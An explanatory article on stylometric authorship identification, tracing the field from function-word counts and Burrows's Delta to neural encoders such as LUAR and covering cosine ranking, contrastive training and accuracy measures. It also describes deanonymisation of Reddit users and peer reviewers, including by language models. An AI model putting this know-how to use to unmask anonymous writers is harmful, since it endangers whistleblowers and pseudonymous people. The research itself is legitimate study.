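# Neural authorship embeddings: how they match writers by cosine similarity, and whether they can identify anonymous authors

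## What does it mean to identify a writer by style?

Stylometry is the quantitative study of writing style. Its oldest task is authorship identification, which means working out who wrote a text from its wording, punctuation and sentence structure. For most of the field's history, analysts compared texts on a few dozen or a few hundred features they chose by hand, such as how often "the" occurs. Newer systems use a neural network to convert one or more texts into a vector, a long list of numbers, called an authorship embedding. Developers train the network so that texts by the same author get similar embeddings. A program then compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher the more alike they are.

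Old and new methods both assume that a language offers many ways to say the same thing and that a writer tends to repeat the same choices. Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026) illustrates this with three sentences from Hoover about people who cannot find anyone suitable to look after a woman. The facts are the same in all three, but the wording and grammar differ. One has the phrase "at a loss", another has "care-giver" where the others have "attendant", and the third makes the search its grammatical subject: "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament." A single sentence reveals little about its author, but a writer's preferences become clearer over thousands of words.

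Wang describes a small experiment by Barlow and Nini (2025) that supports this. Eighteen writers each summarised the same source text twice, thirty days apart. Each writer produced at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in both of their summaries and nowhere else in the data. A string that is unique among eighteen writers may not be unique in a larger group. Barlow and Nini attribute individuality to the combination of many ordinary constructions, not to isolated phrases.

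### Function words, character n-grams and Delta

The classical features of style include function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "to" and "she". Analysts chose them because everyone uses them constantly, so an analyst can estimate their rates reliably, and because they depend less on the topic than nouns do.

A famous case of identifying writers by style is the Federalist Papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the new US Constitution. Authorship of twelve of them was disputed between Hamilton and Madison. When the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the question in the early 1960s, sentence length didn't help, because the averages were 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison, according to Time magazine. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times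 in every thousand words, 18 times as often as Madison. Mosteller and Wallace combined 30 such words and, according to the website History of Information, showed that Madison very likely wrote the disputed papers. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, calls this the most important breakthrough in stylometry. Rudman (2012) disagrees with the consensus for Madison and argues that many of the twelve, if not all, were collaborations, which would make it wrong to attribute them to either man alone.

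A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. The phrase "of the" contains the 3-grams "of ", "f t", " th" and "the". Counting n-grams captures small words, word endings, spelling and punctuation without software to analyze grammar, but it also captures subject matter. For example, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, note that the 4-gram "f th" occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy".

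Punctuation can help distinguish writers, even when function words are already used. In an experiment that Wang reports, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts, and the analysts tried to tell the students apart two at a time. They reached 81.5% accuracy with sixty function words, where guessing would give 50%, and 88.1% with fifty function words and eight punctuation marks. But a feature's usefulness depends on which texts are compared. In 2015, Sapkota and colleagues sorted character 3-grams (sequences of three characters) into ten types. The type with a punctuation mark in the middle performed worst when the known and questioned texts came from the same domain, and best on a set of Guardian articles where the domain changed.

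The standard way to turn word rates into a distance is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. The analyst takes the N most frequent words in a collection and works out each word's share of each text. Then comes the z-score: the word's share minus its average share across the collection, divided by the standard deviation. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

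$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

Nini gives an example with two words. In text A, "the" makes up 7% of the words and "of" 4%; in text B, they make up 3% and 10%. Both words average 2% across the collection, with standard deviations of 1 for "the" and 2 for "of". The z-scores are then 5 and 1 for A, and 1 and 4 for B, so Delta is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. A small Delta means that two texts depart from the norm in similar ways, and the analyst attributes the disputed text to the candidate with the smallest Delta. Real applications use hundreds or thousands of words. A later variant, Cosine Delta, compares the angle between the two lists of z-scores, and Evert and colleagues found that it worked better on novels.

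### Attribution, verification and linking accounts

Attribution means choosing the author of a query from a set of candidates, or ranking those candidates. The query is a text, or group of texts, by an unknown author, and the candidates are known authors with samples of their writing. The problem is closed-set if the true author is known to be among the candidates and open-set if they might not be. A ranking always puts someone first, even when the true author is missing, so an open-set system needs a further rule that lets it answer "none of these". Wang notes that the closed-set assumption is often false in historical, forensic and web-scale work.

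The number of candidates varies widely. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, reports that forensic linguists usually choose among fewer than a dozen people, and in many cases two, because the circumstances have already ruled out everyone else. Computer scientists have tried to pick out one blogger from 100,000.

Verification is the narrower question of whether two texts have the same author. Any attribution problem can be broken down into verification questions, one for each candidate. Linking two accounts is verification with a whole posting history on each side, as when a moderator suspects that a banned user has come back under a new name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting individual Reddit users' histories at a point in time and trying to match the halves. Their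 program used language models to extract clues to identity from the posts, so it is possible to link accounts with little or no attention to style.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers report results in several units, and a figure in one does not convert into another.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at k (R@k), or Success@k | Share of queries whose true author is among the k highest-ranked candidates | For four queries the true author ranks 1st, 2nd, 10th and 50th: R@1 is 25% and R@8 is 50% |
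| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | Average of 1 divided by the rank of the true author | The same four queries: (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02)/4 = 0.405 |
| AUC | Chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair | Same-author pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, different-author pairs 0.7 and 0.3: three of the four comparisons come out right, so AUC is 0.75 |
| Equal error rate (EER) | Error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent | At some threshold, 10 of 100 same-author pairs score too low and 10 of 100 different-author pairs score too high: EER is 10% |
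| Precision | Share of the system's named authors who are correct | A system names someone for 50 of 200 queries and is right 45 times: precision is 90% |

The system in the last row is right nine times out of ten when it gives a name, but it finds the author of only 45 texts in 200. Precision should therefore be reported with the share of texts whose author the system finds. R@k and MRR depend on the number of candidates. With ten candidates, random guessing gives an R@8 of 80%, while its AUC is 0.5 however many candidates there are.

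### Topic, genre and register

Topic is what a text is about. Genre is its conventional form, such as the novel, the opinion column or the product review. Register is how language varies with the purpose, participants and medium of a situation. Most people, for example, write differently to a bank than to a friend. Genre and register overlap, and Wang does not always separate them.

All of these affect the features that analysts count. Wang imagines a writer whose known texts are about theatre. The letter pair "th" will be unusually common in them, so a program that counts letter pairs will be biased towards other people's texts about theatre and against the same writer's texts about anything else. Recognising an author by subject matter instead of manner of writing is called a topic shortcut. Topic can affect function words too. In a study of two Greek journalists who both wrote on culture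 and politics, Mikros and Argiri (2007) found that topic significantly affected four of ten frequent function words. They then kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral. With those, a classifier could no longer tell culture from politics (49%, which is chance), but it still told the two journalists apart 93% of the time, down from 96%. This is good evidence that something other than topic distinguishes writers, at least for two people in one genre.

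### Idiolect or register?

Linguists disagree about what in a text identifies its writer. Coulthard holds that every native speaker has an individual version of the language, an idiolect, which shows in habitual combinations of words. Coulthard's early example is the Unabomber case. Someone had been posting bombs in the United States since 1978, and in 1995 the Washington Post printed the bomber's 35,000-word manifesto. A man told the FBI that it sounded like his brother, and mentioned the phrase "cool-headed logician". The FBI found a 300-word article, written a decade earlier, in the brother's cabin and pointed to words and phrases that it shared with the manifesto. A linguist for the defence singled out twelve of them, including "clearly", "presumably" and "thereabouts", and objected that anyone arguing a case might use them. The FBI then searched the web and found about three million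 documents containing at least one of the twelve, but only 69 containing them all, and all 69 were versions of the manifesto.

This shows how rare a combination of common words can be, but not that everyone has such a combination. A 35,000-word text also has far more room for all twelve than most web pages do. Coulthard also thinks the phrase "linguistic fingerprint" is misleading, because any sample of writing gives only partial information about the writer's idiolect, and most suicide notes and threatening letters are well under 200 words long.

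In Nini's theory, a person's grammar is the set of word sequences and patterns that the person can produce automatically. These become automatic through repetition, so people with different histories end up with different sets. For example, one writer has "rather than", "try to" and "sort of" where another has "instead of", "try and" and "kind of". Their function-word counts will differ, even though neither has a preference for "to" or "of" as individual words. Because the set changes over time, Nini defines an idiolect as the series of a person's grammars over a lifetime. Nini accepts the comparison to a fingerprint only within a limited period, whose length the theory does not specify.

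The evidence for idiolects is mixed. Zhu and Jurgens, in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021), found consistent individual variation in online texts as short as 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). But Johnson and Wright, in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution* (2014), reported growing concern in the field over how hard it is to substantiate a theory of idiolect.

In *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, Grieve (2023) accepts that stylometry works but disputes that it works because each person has their own dialect. Linguists who study dialect count how often people use a form rather than its alternatives, such as "swam" rather than "swimmed". Words like "the" and "of" have no such alternatives, so Grieve argues that a theory of dialects cannot explain why counting them works. He proposes instead that authors write in slightly different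 registers even when writing for the same purpose.

Grieve compared 130 Daily Telegraph columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, a fellow conservative of similar age and education. Grieve first condensed the 50 most common function words statistically into a few combined scales. On the main scale, 94.6% of Hague's columns fell on one side of zero and 91.5% of Moore's on the other. Grieve then repeated the exercise with 66 grammatical features of the kind linguists use to compare registers, and the figures were 96.2% for Hague and 94.6% for Moore. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90, ignoring the sign. The grammatical scores have a plain interpretation. Moore tells stories, using past tenses and third-person pronouns, while Hague expounds, using abstract nouns and "will". The function-word scores therefore also reflected how each man argues.

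Two columnists on one newspaper are weak evidence for a general claim, and Grieve asks for more research. Grieve also does not deny that idiolects exist. Nini and colleagues have since built a verification method on Nini's theory. It measures how much more probable a text's grammatical patterns are for the candidate than for other writers, and it outperformed seven established methods in tests on twelve datasets. This gives the theory some support but cannot settle the dispute, because a habit of storytelling would show up in the same patterns. A better test would compare the same writers' work in different situations, such as columns and private email, because entrenched phrases should at least partly carry over, whereas a preference for narrative in opinion columns may not. Wang takes no side and recommends this kind of comparison.

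### Who uses the technique, and who stands to lose

Forensic analysts compare ransom notes, blackmail letters and disputed confessions with the known writing of suspects. Moderators look for multiple accounts run by one person, and universities look for essays that students paid someone else to write. Historians use stylometry both to make attributions and to reject them. In *Ghostwriting and collective authorship in the Enlightenment*, Tricoire, Martynenko and Csapó combined it with source criticism and rejected Diderot's authorship of almost all the passages in Raynal's *Histoire des deux Indes* that earlier scholars had credited to him.

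Identifying writers by style could harm people who write expecting to stay anonymous. An employer looking for a whistleblower is in much the same position as Coulthard's forensic linguist, with a short list of people who could have known and plenty of signed email from each. Peer reviewers and pseudonymous posters have been protected by the number of possible authors and the effort of searching through them. Lermen and colleagues argue that this protection no longer holds, and Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that a general language model could often name an anonymous reviewer or an active Reddit user from a single text.

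## How does cosine similarity turn texts into a ranked list of authors?

Embedding systems compare texts by angle, as Cosine Delta does, but the vectors come from a neural network, called the encoder. The search for an author then has four steps, and they are the same whichever encoder supplies the vectors:

1. Run each candidate's known writing through the encoder and store the vector under the candidate's name.
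2. Run the query through the same encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each stored vector.
4. Sort the candidates from the highest cosine to the lowest.

The top-ranked candidate is the query's nearest neighbour. An investigator can take that name as the answer, or use the first eight or the first hundred names as a shortlist for closer study.

The quality of the list depends on the encoder. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) compared five encoders on the same search over 111,396 Reddit users. Each stored vector was made from 16 comments, and each of the 25,000 queries from 16 other comments. LUAR, an encoder trained to recognise authors (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*), ranked the right user in the top eight for 82%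 of queries, compared with 15% for a general-purpose sentence encoder.

### The formula and an example

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(q,a)=\frac{q\cdot a}{\|q\|\,\|a\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

The dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

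LUAR's vectors have 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose there are three candidates and the query's vector is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Candidate A's vector is (4, 2, 3), which has length √29, or about 5.385. Its dot product with the query is 2×4 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 16, so the cosine is 16/(3 × 5.385) ≈ 0.990.

| Candidate | Vector | Dot product with query | Length | Cosine | Angle |
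|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2, 3) | 16 | 5.385 | 0.990 | 8° |
| B | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 3 | 0.889 | 27° |
| C | (2, −1, 2) | 7 | 3 | 0.778 | 39° |

The ranking is A, B, C. In a real system, the individual numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning such as "uses many commas". Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that a neural network learns its features without identifying them, which makes it hard to judge how much they depend on the kind of text in the training data.

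### Why the length of a vector does not count

If we double every number in A's vector, it becomes (8, 4, 6). The dot product doubles to 32 and the length doubles to 10.77, so the cosine is still 0.990. Straight-line distance does depend on length. The original A is 2.45 from the query, B is 1.41 and C is 2, so ranking by distance would put B first and A last.

The two measures agree once every vector has the same length. Dividing a vector by its own length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and points the same way. This step is called normalisation. For unit vectors u and v, the cosine is simply the dot product, and the squared distance follows from it:

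$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos(u,v)$$

In the example, the squared distances after normalisation are 0.019 for A, 0.222 for B and 0.444 for C. A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so ranking by highest cosine or by smallest distance gives the same list.

Normalisation improves attribution even with plain word counts. Quadratic Delta, a variant of Burrows's Delta, adds up the squared differences between two texts' z-scores, so it differs from Cosine Delta only in leaving out normalisation. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, compared the measures on 75 novels in each of three languages, with three novels by each of 25 authors. A program sorted the novels into 25 groups without author labels. With Cosine Delta, it grouped most of them correctly whether the word list had hundreds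 of words or thousands. Quadratic Delta did worse throughout, and its results deteriorated as the list grew beyond about 500 words.

A follow-up by Evert, Jannidis and colleagues (2016), *Outliers or Key Profiles?*, tested two explanations for why normalisation helps. The first was that it works by limiting a few extreme z-scores, but it hardly reduced their number, and cutting every z-score off at 2 or −2 helped less than normalisation did. The second was that an author is recognisable by which words they overuse and underuse, regardless of how much. Replacing every z-score with +1 (above average), 0 (unremarkable) or −1 (below average) worked almost as well as normalisation. This supports the second explanation, in which the direction of the vector identifies the author better than its length.

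That result came from word counts in novels and may not hold for learned vectors. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give a separate argument for normalising the vectors of neural encoders, based on how they are trained. Training rewards an encoder for scoring the right match above the wrong ones. Without normalisation, the encoder could widen the gap between those scores by lengthening all its vectors, without changing which texts are closest in direction.

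There is also some evidence from authorship matching that normalisation helps. In *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, Andrews and Bishop (2019) trained one version of their encoder for comparison by straight-line distance and another for comparison by cosine. The first had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.38 and the second 0.52. The second version's training also required a minimum angular gap between authors, so normalisation may account for only part of the improvement.

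### Adding an author without retraining

An embedding system has no output tied to a particular author, so the operator can add someone by running their writing through the encoder once and storing the resulting vector. A conventional classifier has one output for each author, and the outputs add up to one. Adding an author therefore requires a new output and retraining, so that the classifier can distinguish the new author from all the others.

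Andrews and Bishop used a classifier to train their encoder and then discarded it. The classifier needed 512 weights for each of the 120,601 Reddit users in the training data, almost 62 million in all, or about three times as many as the encoder. They then tested the encoder on 111,396 users, 42,121 of whom were not in the training data. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.52 overall and 0.50 for the new users. This version also used the time of each post and the forum where it appeared, so the figures do not measure style alone.

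Andrews and Bishop argue that the encoder can place authors it has not seen before because the features it measures are common to many people and only the combination is distinctive. These new authors were still Reddit users posting a month later, though, which is an easier test than a new kind of writing.

Replacing the encoder is more work than adding an author. Separately trained encoders use unrelated coordinates, so the operator has to encode every candidate's writing again with the new one.

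### Why several texts are better than one

A single text reflects the writer's habits, but also its subject, its occasion and the writer's mood. Combining several texts into one vector cancels some of these other influences. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has written two texts with vectors (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), which differ because the texts have different subjects. Each has a cosine of 0.905 with the query, barely ahead of B. Their average, (2, 1, 2), is the same as the query's vector, so its cosine is 1.

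Real variations don't cancel exactly. But if they are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so an average of 16 texts has about a quarter of the error of one text. If all 16 texts are about gardening, the variations aren't independent, and the average still reflects that topic. Wang adds that a candidate with one long document gets a different kind of vector from a candidate with many short messages, even if both wrote the same number of words.

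LUAR uses a learned combination instead of a plain average. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' tests, it combined 16 Reddit comments or 16 Amazon reviews into one vector and treated a long story as a collection of paragraphs. Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, trained an encoder on samples ranging from a single post to months of activity, so that a user can compare an account with a long history to a new one. The query can also be a collection. Andrews and Bishop found that accuracy rose as they added posts to each sample.

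### What a search costs

A stored number usually takes four bytes, so a million candidates with 512 numbers each take 1,000,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 2 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory. If the stored vectors are already normalised, each cosine is a dot product with 512 multiplications. Comparing one query with a million candidates then takes 512 million multiplications and about as many additions, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

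Encoding the texts takes more computation than comparing their embeddings, but the system encodes each text only once. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) compared 21,002 queries with 21,808 candidate texts, which makes 458 million pairs. An encoder has to process only the 42,810 individual texts, while a network that reads both texts of a pair together would have to run 458 million times.

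A common compromise is to use the fast search to produce a shortlist and have a slower model read only the texts on it. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) uses a large language model (LLM) as the slower model and reports both Success@8 and Success@100. Success@100 matters because the LLM can only reorder the names on the shortlist, so if the shortlist has 100 names and the true author ranked 101st, the LLM cannot recover them. Other systems keep many vectors for each text instead of one, which preserves more detail but takes more storage and computation.

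Comparing every pair among a million accounts takes much more computation, roughly 256 trillion multiplications for about 500 billion pairs. For very large collections, Andrews and Bishop suggest approximate nearest-neighbour search, which typically sorts the stored vectors into groups in advance and compares a query only with the most promising groups. This is faster but sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour. Searching a hundred thousand candidates needs no special hardware. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did it on ordinary processors with Faiss, a free software library for searching vectors.

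### What the score does not mean

If A wrote the query but is missing from the list, B becomes the nearest neighbour with the same score as before, 0.889. The new list looks as orderly as the old one. Adding wrong candidates can raise the best wrong score but never lower it, because each is another chance of a close resemblance.

A cosine of 0.889 is also not an 88.9% probability that B wrote the text. The cosines of A, B and C add up to 2.66, and a cosine can be negative. To interpret a cosine as evidence, an analyst needs other texts whose authors are known. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, did this with 2,287 bloggers and two posts by each, every post about 1,000 characters long. They set aside a fifth of the bloggers and computed cosines for same-author and different-author pairs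 among them. From these they fitted a formula that converts a cosine s into a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one person wrote both texts than if two people did:

$$\ln \mathrm{LR}=\alpha+\beta s$$

The fitted values of α and β hold only for that encoder and for similar texts. Ghatpande and colleagues also acknowledge that cosine measures how similar two texts are but not how typical their style is, which the conversion does not correct. Two texts in a very common style and two in a rare one can both score 0.9, although the rare-style match is stronger evidence of shared authorship. They used cosine because the alternative they considered needs several texts per author.

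A candidate's rank also depends on where their vector lies relative to the others. Someone whose vector is near the average of all the vectors will be fairly close to many queries. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that such people rank higher on average for texts they did not write. With LUAR, one Reddit user was in the top ten almost ten times as often as would be expected from a random ordering.

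Scores from two encoders are not comparable, because a score of 0.8 might be unusually high for one and ordinary for the other. An encoder that packs its vectors into a small region gives high cosines even to texts by different authors, while one that spreads them out gives such texts low cosines. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues measured how far authors lay from the centre under their five encoders and found that the distributions differed considerably.

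Even with a single encoder, a good ranking does not guarantee that one cut-off will work for every query. Suppose the true author scores 0.90 and the best wrong candidate 0.85 for one query, while for another query they score 0.60 and 0.50. Both rankings put the true author first, but any cut-off low enough to accept the true author in the second query also accepts the wrong candidate in the first. Huang and colleagues tested 47 general-purpose models without training them further, and found that the best model at ranking was not the best at deciding whether two texts had the same author. The best at ranking put a text by the right author in the top five for 25.8% of queries, but had an equal error rate of 15.7% when judging pairs. Another model ranked slightly worse, at 24.7%, but had an equal error rate of 7.6%, the lowest of the 47.

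## How is LUAR built and trained?

LUAR is the third in a line of systems for matching Reddit accounts, and Rivera Soto and colleagues built it on the first two. Several later encoders keep its overall design and change one part.

### The systems before LUAR

Andrews and Bishop's encoder took in the text, hour and forum of each Reddit post. It processed the text with convolutions, small filters that slide along the text and respond to sequences of two to five tokens. They work like n-grams, except that training determines which sequences count. Much of the accuracy came from the hour and forum. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.52 with all three inputs and 0.20 with the text alone.

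Khan and colleagues kept most of this design but trained it differently. With Andrews and Bishop's training classifier, a million accounts would have taken 512 million weights. Khan and colleagues used the triplet loss instead. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The triplet loss compares three samples of writing:

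$$\max\bigl(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\bigr)$$

Here *a* and *p* are samples from the same account, *n* is a sample from a different account, *d* is the distance between two vectors and *m* is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once *n* is farther from *a* than *p* is by at least *m*. The formula does not involve the total number of accounts, so Khan and colleagues could train on 300 million posts by a million accounts. On Andrews and Bishop's test, the mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.63, or 0.37 with the text alone. Khan and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the extra data, because researchers considered Andrews and Bishop's loss better.

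LUAR uses the same million accounts but only their text. On the same test its mean reciprocal rank was 0.50, nearly as good as that of Andrews and Bishop's system when it also used the time and the forum. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a version of LUAR with convolutions in place of its main text encoder, which scored 0.42, so the text encoder accounts for a large part of the improvement over Khan and colleagues' 0.37.

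### From sixteen comments to 512 numbers

LUAR turns a collection into a vector in six steps:

1. Take a random run of 32 tokens from each of up to 16 consecutive documents, or paragraphs of one long document.
2. Run each excerpt through SBERT, a pretrained sentence encoder, which gives every token a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the tokens around it.
3. Take a weighted average of the token vectors in each excerpt, which leaves one vector of 768 numbers per excerpt.
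4. Apply self-attention across the excerpts. This replaces each excerpt's vector with a weighted mixture of all of them, using weights that depend on how the vectors relate to one another.
5. Apply max-pooling, which keeps the largest value among the excerpts in each of the 768 positions.
6. Multiply the result by a learned matrix to get 512 numbers.

With 16 excerpts, step 2 produces 16 × 32 × 768 = 393,216 numbers, which step 3 reduces to 12,288 and step 5 to 768. In SBERT's standard form, the weights in step 3 only exclude the padding added to short excerpts. Max-pooling keeps a feature that is strong in one excerpt even if the others lack it, while averaging weakens it. For example, if two excerpts have the vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), max-pooling gives (0.7, 0.9) and averaging gives (0.45, 0.5).

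SBERT is a version of BERT, a neural network that Google trained to fill in missing words. SBERT's developers trained it further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. According to *Layered Insights* (Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), LUAR uses a small six-layer version called paraphrase-distilroberta, named for its training on paraphrases. This is an odd starting point for recognising authors, because that training teaches the network to ignore differences in wording. However, Rivera Soto and colleagues updated all its weights when they trained LUAR.

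The 32-token limit comes from the earlier systems. Khan and colleagues chose it after finding that Reddit posts average about 43 tokens. With this limit, a full training sample contains at most 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, and includes only a small part of any long comment. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* lists this truncation among the reasons LUAR does worse than newer encoders on longer documents.

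The number of documents in a sample varies, as in Khan and colleagues' training. The program draws this number from a distribution weighted towards large samples. The average is just under 13 documents, and about nine samples in ten contain more than eight.

### Account names as free labels

Training requires pairs of texts that the same person wrote. Every Reddit post already has an account name, so nobody has to label these pairs by hand. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, contrast this with labelling style itself, which they consider too complex for people to annotate in detail.

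Accounts don't correspond exactly to authors, because one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. Andrews and Bishop expected a small amount of such noise and pointed out that neural networks had coped with noisy labels in other fields. If someone has two accounts among the million, training may wrongly push their embeddings apart, but only when both accounts are in the same batch, the group of samples processed in one training step. LUAR's batches contain 128 random authors, so a batch with one of the accounts has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including the other. Shared accounts cause errors more often, because any two samples from a shared account may be by different people. Khan and colleagues left out accounts with more than 1,000 posts in the year to reduce the number of bots and spammers, but this doesn't remove shared accounts.

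Rivera Soto and colleagues also required at least 100 posts per account, so that each had enough history to sample from. The training posts date from July 2015 to June 2016. They tested LUAR on Reddit comments from September 2016, so the encoder could not succeed by recognising passages or short-lived events from its training data. About 35% of the test accounts also appear in the training data, with earlier comments.

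Rivera Soto and colleagues trained separate encoders on Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and the choice of data made a large difference. When they cut the Reddit data to 100,000 authors, the share of fan fiction queries with the right author in the top eight fell from 41.6% to 36.7%. But increasing the number of Amazon reviewers from 100,000 to 500,000 raised that share by only about 2%. They suggest that Reddit users write about a wider range of topics, so an encoder trained on Reddit relies less on topic to tell people apart.

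### The contrastive loss

Each LUAR batch contains 256 collections, two from each of 128 randomly chosen authors. The network turns every collection into a vector, and the loss measures how well the vectors pair up. Rivera Soto and colleagues took the loss from Khosla and colleagues' work on supervised contrastive learning. Written as a quantity to minimise, it is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in I}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in I\setminus\{i\}}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

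The symbols are as follows:

- *I* is the set of collections in the batch, numbered 1 to 256.
- *z<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of collection *i*, normalised to length 1, so *z<sub>i</sub>* · *z<sub>j</sub>* is the cosine similarity of collections *i* and *j*.
- *P(i)* is the set of other collections in the batch by the author of *i*, and |*P(i)*| is how many there are. In LUAR's batches there is one.
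- *I* \ {*i*} is every collection in the batch except *i* itself.
- *τ* (tau) is the temperature, a number that controls how much small differences in cosine matter. LUAR uses 0.01.
- exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm.

The fraction is the probability of picking the correct match for each collection from the other 255 in the batch. It equals the correct match's share of the total score. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

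Suppose the matching collection (the positive) has a cosine of 0.80 with the query, and the only collection by someone else (the negative) has a cosine of 0.75. Dividing by 0.01 turns these into 80 and 75. After exponentiation, the positive's score is exp(5), or about 148, times the negative's, so its probability is 148/(148 + 1) = 0.993. The loss for this query is 0.007, close to its minimum of zero.

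A real batch has 254 negatives. If each has a cosine of 0.75, the probability is 148/(148 + 254) = 0.37 and the loss is 1.0. The right collection still ranks first, but the loss is now about 150 times as large. To reach a probability of 0.99 against 254 equal negatives, the encoder has to widen the gap from 0.05 to about 0.10.

The temperature matters as much as the number of negatives. With the same cosines, the probability of the right collection is:

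| Temperature | One negative at 0.75 | 254 negatives at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.004 |

Random guessing among 255 candidates would give a probability of 0.004. At a temperature of 1, a cosine gap of 0.05 barely improves on that. Even perfect separation, with the positive at 1 and every negative at −1, would give only 0.03. A low temperature magnifies differences in cosine so that they have a larger effect on the loss.

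### What the training rewards

A feature lowers the loss if it stays the same across one account's samples and distinguishes that account from the other 127 in the batch. Because the samples come from different parts of a user's history, a mood or a passing interest helps less than a habit. Andrews and Bishop's examples of lasting features are unusual words, misspellings and patterns of activity. But the formula doesn't refer to style, so a user's lasting interest in one subject would lower the loss just as well.

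The loss also depends only on the cosines between vectors, so rotating all the vectors together would leave it unchanged. This is why the individual numbers in a vector have no plain meaning and why separately trained encoders use unrelated coordinates.

The negatives most similar to the query affect training the most, because the derivative of a query's loss with respect to a negative's cosine is that negative's probability divided by *τ*. Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.80, one negative has 0.79 and the other 253 have 0.50. The positive then has a probability of 0.73 and the close negative has practically all of the remaining 0.27, so the other 253 have no measurable effect.

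An encoder has to learn to distinguish people who write alike, but random batches seldom contain such people. If one account in 10,000 writes much like a given user, a batch with 127 other accounts will include one only about once in 80 times. Researchers have dealt with this by making the batches bigger or by choosing what goes into them.

### Bigger batches: PART and STAR

*PART* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and colleagues, 2022) starts from RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. Its developers kept RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained only a smaller network on top, an LSTM that reads the token vectors forward and backward. Each training batch had two texts from each of up to 2,048 authors. The input is a single text of up to 512 tokens instead of a collection of excerpts.

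PART uses the InfoNCE loss, which arranges the batch as a square table of cosines. The rows are the authors' first texts and the columns their second texts, so the right matches lie on the diagonal. Each text has one positive and 2,047 negatives. Khosla and colleagues' loss extends InfoNCE by allowing any number of positives with the same label, as *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains. At LUAR's temperature, a positive with a cosine of 0.80 against 2,047 negatives at 0.75 would have a probability of 0.07, compared with 0.37 for LUAR's batches.

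Huertas-Tato and colleagues trained PART on books, blogs and employee emails from the energy company Enron. They also trained a version on the emails alone, which had too few authors for batches larger than 64. When picking the author of a blog text from ten candidates, this version was right 21% of the time, compared with 39% for RoBERTa-large without any training on authors. The researchers attribute the poor result to the small batches. But the email data were also noisy and came from only about a hundred people, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of batch size.

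Three of the same researchers, Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, then built STAR, which they describe as an upgrade of PART in *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023). It uses Khosla and colleagues' loss and batches of 16,384 texts, apparently 16 by each of 1,024 authors, although the paper's notation is inconsistent. The training data are 4.5 million texts by about 73,000 authors from books, blogs, Twitter and Reddit. Each source supplies a quarter of the authors in a batch, so the 1,270 book authors are heavily overrepresented. Training took a month on one GPU.

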